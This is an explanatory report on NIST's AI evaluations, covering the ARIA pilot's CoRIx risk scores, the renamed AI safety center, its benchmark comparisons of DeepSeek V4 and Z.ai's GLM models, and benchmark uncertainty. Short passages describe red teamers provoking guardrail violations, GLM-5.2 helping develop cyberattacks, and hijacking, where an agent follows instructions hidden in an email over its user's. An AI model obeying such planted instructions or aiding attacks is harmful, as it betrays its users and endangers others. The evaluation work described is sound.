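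Even the harmless failures were hard to recognize. In the full report, NIST (2025) counts 964 risk assessments by four annotators. In 741 of these, the annotator reached the question of whether the application had violated a guardrail, one of the scenario's rules about what to share and what to withhold. Annotators answered "yes" 185 times, "no" 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times (15 percent). The violation rate was therefore between 25 percent, if none of the undecided cases was a violation, and 40 percent, if all of them were. Neither figure is a rate for ordinary use, since the dialogues include those in which red teamers were trying to cause violations. In the other 223 assessments, the annotator did not reach this question because they had answered "no" or "unable to determine" to the preceding one.

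### Working out a CoRIx score

NIST combines the annotations and questionnaires into the Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx), a score from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk. Fenwick, a law firm, noted that the index was designed with ten dimensions, including all seven of the framework's characteristics. The pilot's published scores cover only one of the seven, validity and reliability. NIST chose which questions were relevant to that characteristic after testing was over, but intends to choose them while designing future tests.

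CoRIx is calculated using what NIST calls a measurement tree. Individual answers sit at the bottom, and each higher point summarizes the points directly below it using a rule the designers choose, such as an average. Mark Przybocki, who heads the NIST division responsible, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that a single number is not enough for systems this complex. CoRIx does produce a single number, but a reader can trace it down the tree to the individual answers.

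Application A was a travel planner. Its scores near the top of the tree were:

| Test | Annotators | Testers | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | none | 0.72 |
| Red teaming | 3.52 | 2.24 | 2.88 |
| Field testing | 3.06 | 1.67 | 2.36 |

The combined red-teaming score is the average of the two groups' scores:

(3.52 + 2.24) / 2 = 2.88

Field testing works the same way, apart from rounding. Model testing has no human testers to survey, so it uses only the annotators' score. The published overall score is 2.88, which is the highest of the three combined scores; their average would be 1.99. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the mathematics of measurement trees, confirms that the top level takes the maximum and the levels below it take averages, with medians for some of the field-testing data.

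Taking the maximum is cautious, because a good result in one test can't offset a bad result in another. But the overall score then comes entirely from the test with the worst result, however little data that test had. Application C, a meal planner, scored 6.30 in model testing, 3.39 in red teaming and 2.80 in field testing. Its overall score was therefore 6.30, but would have been 3.39 without model testing.

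The model test for meal planning consisted of eight fixed prompts. Seven asked how to make hamburgers and hot dogs for July 4th, with variations such as a nut allergy, a $50 budget, or "the more raw, the better." The annotators' answers to five questions about the results average out to the published score:

(9.00 + 7.00 + 5.33 + 4.24 + 5.95) / 5 = 6.30

The 9.00 was for basic functionality, which suggests that the planner could barely do its job. The field testers' own ratings had a median of 2.03, which is fairly favorable. Greenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the high scores come from small samples and suggest three explanations for the gap. Users may have missed faults that annotators caught, the application may handle isolated automated prompts badly, or the script may not resemble how people plan meals. The wording of the prompts gives some support to the last two explanations.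 Two prompts begin "Actually, this is what I meant," which would make little sense if the application had no memory of the previous message.

Random error makes the maximum even less reliable. An application can look riskier than it is simply because NIST tested it three times and kept the worst result. If an application's true score is 3 in all three tests, and each measured score has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of the three will average about 3.85.

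### What the scores can support

The pilot supports the idea that the kind of test matters. Annotators answered five questions about all three sets of dialogues, plus others that they did not use for model testing. On the five shared questions, the travel planner averaged 0.72 in scripted model testing, 2.13 in field testing and 3.04 in red teaming. A developer who had run only the script would have missed most of the problems that people found. For the meal planner, however, the script gave by far the worst result. At least in samples this small, scripted tests did not err in a consistent direction that an evaluator could correct for.

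NIST warns that comparing the applications' scores is not meaningful, because each published score is for a different application doing a different task. The meal planner's score of 6.30 is therefore not evidence that it is riskier than the travel planner, which scored 2.88. Even on a shared task, a measurement tree would leave many pairs of systems unranked. Greenberg and colleagues prove that trees with the same structure and rules have only a partial order. Under their definition, one system ranks as less risky than another only if its score is no higher at any point in the tree and is lower at some point. If one system did better under attack but worse in ordinary use, neither would rank above the other.

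The annotators' question about superfluous content also seems to have barely distinguished the three applications. They scored 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 in field testing, and all three scored 4.69 in red teaming. Such close agreement between applications with different jobs may owe more to the annotators, or to the conversion of their answers to a ten-point scale, than to the applications, although Greenberg and colleagues treat superfluous content as a recurring risk and chatbots do tend to ramble. Leaving the question out would lower the annotators' field-testing score for the travel planner from 3.06 to 2.34.

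None of the published scores has a stated uncertainty. NIST lists "capturing and propagating measurement uncertainty" among the work still to do, and Greenberg and colleagues give its absence as a reason not to rank models. Some illustrative numbers show how much it could matter. If the annotators' and testers' averages each had an independent uncertainty of 0.5, the travel planner's combined score in red teaming would have this uncertainty:

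√(0.5² + 0.5²) / 2 ≈ 0.35

If the field testing score were equally uncertain, the difference between the two scores would be 0.52, give or take 0.5, and NIST could hardly tell whether the planner did worse under attack or in ordinary use. The real uncertainties may be smaller or larger. Greenberg and colleagues drew on questionnaires from 51 red teamers but only 19 field testers, and annotators' indecision about guardrails would add further uncertainty.

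### Guidance for building tests

NIST has followed the pilot with guidance on how organizations can design their own evaluations. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft released on August 7, is named for TEVV, NIST's abbreviation for test, evaluation, verification and validation. It describes a four-stage method for turning an organization's goals into an assessment. The assessment is made up of "Events" and "Tools," which produce data on "Blocks" related to the qualities the organization wants to measure. For the retailer with the hiring tool, an event might be a trial run on old applications, and a block might hold the difference in selection rates between men and women. NIST means the method to work for any kind of AI, from simple statistical models to agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. On September 18, NIST published the *ARIA Evaluation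 Planning Manual*, which outlines the components of an ARIA-style evaluation.

In these documents, NIST lets organizations choose the tests as well as the limits. That suits a company that wants to know whether a tool works in its own offices, and NIST gives owners of face recognition systems similar advice. But if every company designs its own assessment, their scores will be no easier to compare than search researchers' results were before TREC. NIST took comments on the TEVV-Athlon draft until October 6, and its first question for commenters was how to define testing, evaluation, verification and validation.

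## The AI Safety Institute and its successors, 2023 to 2026

ARIA's stand-ins let NIST test chatbots without asking them for anything dangerous, while a separate unit evaluates whether the most advanced AI models could help someone break into computers or make a weapon. The Commerce Department founded this unit in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026, after a presidential order on terminology. The government now uses "super intelligence," or SI, for what it used to call AI. Under all three names, the center has relied on developers' voluntary cooperation.

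### What changed with the names

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the center access to major new models before and after release. The center could then test models before release, which is called pre-deployment evaluation. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026.

Between those two rounds of agreements, Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick rewrote the center's tasks. NIST (2025) told its outside advisory committee that Lutnick was acting under President Trump's direction. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the current tasks in almost the same words, with "SI" in place of "AI."

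| Stated task | 2023 | June 2025 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance on testing and securing AI models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Standards for authenticating AI-generated content | Yes | No | No |
| Test environments for studying AI's known impacts | Yes | No | No |
| Comparing US and foreign models | No | Yes | Yes |
| Looking for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' models | No | Yes | Yes |
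| Opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments | No | Yes | Yes |

The 2025 change was therefore substantive, while the 2026 one changed very little. Since 2025 the center has been supposed to focus its evaluations on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons." Its actual testing changed less than its stated focus, because it was already testing for some of these risks in 2024.

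In December of that year, the center and its British counterpart published a joint pre-deployment evaluation of OpenAI's o1 model, covering cyberattacks, biology and software development. The American team tested o1 on 40 public hacking challenges. It solved 18 of them (45 percent), while the best older model in the comparison solved 14 (35 percent).

### DeepSeek V4 Pro

The center's most detailed recent comparison concerns DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters and run it. The center needed no agreement with the developer and ran the model on rented cloud hardware in April 2026. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* gives the results on nine benchmarks, with two OpenAI models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for comparison:

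| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% | 46% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software | 81% | 73% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench | Moving programs to another language | 78% | 41% | 60% | 44% |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad and research science | 79% | 74% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 96% | 87% | 91% | 90% |
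| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 79% | No score | 63% | 46% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 90% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 93% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 99% | 92% | 94% | 96% |

To combine such scores, the center borrowed item response theory from school testing. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task depends only on the gap between them:

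probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. The center's software fits abilities and difficulties to the observed successes and failures. It gives the five subject areas equal weight, so three mathematics benchmarks together count as much as one set of abstract puzzles. The center then converts ability to a scale on which a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten.

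DeepSeek V4 scored 800 on this scale, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each with a margin of error of 27 or 28 points. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, the formula predicts that Opus 4.6 will succeed about 76 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 percent.

The center derived the lag from a chart of 35 models, scored on 16 benchmarks and plotted by release date. It fitted one trend line to the leading US models and another to the leading Chinese ones. The Chinese line reaches a given ability about eight months later. DeepSeek V4 performed much like GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. NIST states a margin of error for each model's ability but none for the lag.

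### Two months or eight?

DeepSeek's own technical report supports a different conclusion. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 roughly matches Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were both two months old at the time.

Most of the disagreement comes from three of the nine benchmarks in NIST's table. On the hacking challenges, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, DeepSeek V4 is 14 to 17 percentage points behind Opus 4.6. On the other six, the two models are level, with DeepSeek V4 averaging just under one point better. The center built two of the three benchmarks where DeepSeek V4 trails, and two of the three use tasks that are not public.

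Readers could reasonably suspect that a US agency told to compare American models with those of "adversaries" picked tests that favored the American ones. NIST reports that the center committed to its benchmarks in advance and did not select them by their results. That rules out choosing benchmarks after seeing the scores, but it doesn't show that the set was balanced. The center also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly.

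There is also a good argument for trusting the unpublished tests more. Developers can tune a model to public questions, which sequestered testing is meant to prevent. If tuning explains the gap, the eight-month figure is the better guide to how V4 will handle new work. But V4 may instead be weaker at the three kinds of task the hidden tests cover. A hidden test in mathematics or science, where V4 does well on public questions, could separate the two explanations, but the evaluation had none. Outsiders can't rerun PortBench either, although the center plans to publish a fuller description of it. V4's score on the hacking challenges is partly an estimate, because the center ran only some of them and used the statistical model to fill in the rest.

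Another problem is that the formula represents each model's ability with a single number. V4 matches Opus 4.6 in mathematics but falls well short of it in hacking, so one number can't describe its performance in both. "Eight months behind" is an average across subjects, in some of which the lag is much longer and in others nearly gone, so a bank worried about hackers needs the figure for hacking.

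DeepSeek V4 cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, the only US model both cheap enough and good enough to compare, on five of seven benchmarks. Across the seven, it ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. In 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* had ranked the company's earlier models behind American ones on both cost and performance. The center was evidently willing to publish a finding less flattering to US firms.

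### Z.ai's GLM models

The center has since assessed models from another Chinese company, Z.ai, the latest being GLM-5.3, released on August 14, 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai considered the model so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen the safeguards.

Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, came out in June. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judges that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. It was similar to GPT-5.2, then six months old, in overall ability and to Opus 4.6, then four months old, in hacking ability. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests and also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 on narrow hacking tasks. On longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 was closer to the older Opus 4.5, so AISI put the lag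 at four to seven months. The two bodies have worked together since 2024, so the British result is not fully independent, but it makes the American result less likely to be an artifact of one laboratory's choices.

The center also examined GLM-5.2's safeguards. The model would help develop cyberattacks, and it refused fewer sensitive biology questions than US models did. But it seemed to resist hijacking better than other Chinese open-weight models. In a hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in, say, an email, and an AI agent reading the email follows them instead of its user's. These findings matter to a company that uses the model as supplied. Determined attackers can download the weights and remove the safeguards, so the capability results are a better guide to the risk they pose.

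### How sure is a score?

Most published benchmark scores have no stated uncertainty, according to *evalci* (2026), a paper that introduces software for calculating it. The center published advice on the problem in February 2026 as NIST AI 800-3. NIST's announcement, *New Report*, distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in a test, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider class of questions the test is meant to represent.

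Suppose a model answers 80 percent of 200 questions correctly. The usual formula for the standard error, given by Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, is:

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points

The 95 percent margin is about twice that, so generalized accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 74.5 to 85.5 percent. A competing model that scored 83 percent on another 200 questions of the same kind might be no better.

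The 2.8 points of error have two causes. A model may answer the same question differently on different tries, and the 200 questions may be easier or harder than the class of questions they came from. Running the test ten times and averaging the results reduces only the first kind of error.

For example, if the model always gets 120 of the 200 questions right and has an even chance on each of the other 80, its expected score is (120 + 40) / 200, or 80 percent. The variance of a single answer is 0.16, of which 0.10 comes from randomness in the answers to those 80 questions and 0.06 from differences between questions. With K runs, the standard error for generalized accuracy is √((0.06 + 0.10/K) / 200). The standard error for benchmark accuracy omits the 0.06 because the questions are fixed.

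| Runs | Standard error, these 200 questions | Standard error, the wider class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 points | 2.8 points |
| 10 | 0.7 points | 1.9 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.7 points |

Rerunning the test cannot bring the standard error in the last column below 1.7 points, but a single run on 800 questions would bring it down to 1.4. If the model always got the same 160 questions right and the other 40 wrong, the error would stay at 2.8 points however many times it took the test. With only 40 hacking challenges, the standard error of o1's score was nearly 8 points, so a lead of 10 points was weak evidence of greater skill.

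Even these margins are probably too narrow. The formula assumes that test writers drew the questions independently and at random from the wider class, which they almost never do. Miller found that on one reading test, where many questions share a passage, the true standard error was about three times the naive one.

NIST's preferred remedy is the generalized linear mixed model, which is related to the method used for DeepSeek but more complex. It estimates both the difficulty of each question and the ability of each model, and it usually gives narrower margins of error but requires more assumptions. NIST tried it on 22 models and three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels had little to do with how hard the questions were for the models, which average scores alone would not have shown. Either different things are hard for people and models, or the labels were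 poor.

In January 2026 the center also issued AI 800-2, draft guidance on how to choose benchmarks, run them and report the results. NIST announced it in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) objects that the draft concentrates on accuracy. Two agents may both succeed 70 percent of the time, but one always fails the same tasks while the other fails unpredictably. An operator can avoid giving the first agent the tasks it fails, but can't do that with the second. In the Princeton group's tests of 14 models, reliability had improved much less than accuracy. The objection also applies to the DeepSeek comparison, because all nine of its benchmarks measure only how often a model succeeds.

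AI 800-4, published in March 2026, covers the difficulties of monitoring AI systems after release. In November, NIST opened a draft for comment on measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026).

### Access, secrecy, money and control

No law obliges a US developer to let the center test its models, and a company can decline or withdraw from its agreement. The voluntary arrangement gives the center access that might be hard to compel by law. In March 2026, NIST listed the terms of its agreements with leading developers. The center gets privileged access to models before and after release, and the companies waive their terms of service so that its staff can try to break the models' safeguards. The center shares the results with the companies in confidence.

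Secrecy helps keep attackers from learning how to defeat a model's safeguards, but it leaves the public record lopsided. The model evaluations the center has published since June 2025 mostly concern Chinese models, including NIST's account of Kimi K3's hacking skills. They include American models mainly for comparison. NIST names every developer when it publishes error rates from its face recognition tests, but when the center tests US models in confidence, outsiders can't tell whether it found a serious problem or whether the developer fixed it before release. A short public statement of which dangers the center tested for, and whether it found any, would give attackers little help.

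Technology may make it easier to run a test when the model, the data or the questions must stay confidential. NIST's *Announcement* (2026) describes an agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit, to research ways of doing this. It is unclear how much of the work will stay with the center. In October 2026 the White House set up a Super Intelligence Force to carry out an accord with six leading developers. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that, under the plan, the director of national intelligence may let the industry form its own body for safety and security standards.

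The center is small for its list of duties. Congress appropriated "up to" $10 million for it for fiscal 2026, with no guaranteed minimum. If each employee costs $200,000 a year with overheads, the full amount would pay for 50 people and leave nothing for computing. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has sponsored a House bill that would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called that figure "insufficient" and proposed $100 million in an amendment he later withdrew. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap on how many technical experts the center could hire.

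The House science committee unanimously approved the bill on June 25, 2026. It would write the center into law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The Commerce Department had created the center on its own authority, so a secretary could rename it and change its tasks by announcement, as Lutnick did. During the AD-X2 affair in 1953, another commerce secretary tried to remove the bureau's director over unwelcome test results and had to back down. Lutnick could decide what the center would test, so he had no need to dispute its results. The center's findings on DeepSeek's prices and GLM-5.2's abilities are some evidence that it still reports what it measures. But its tasks also include ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards, which gives foreign developers a reason to doubt its comparisons, even if its staff make them carefully.
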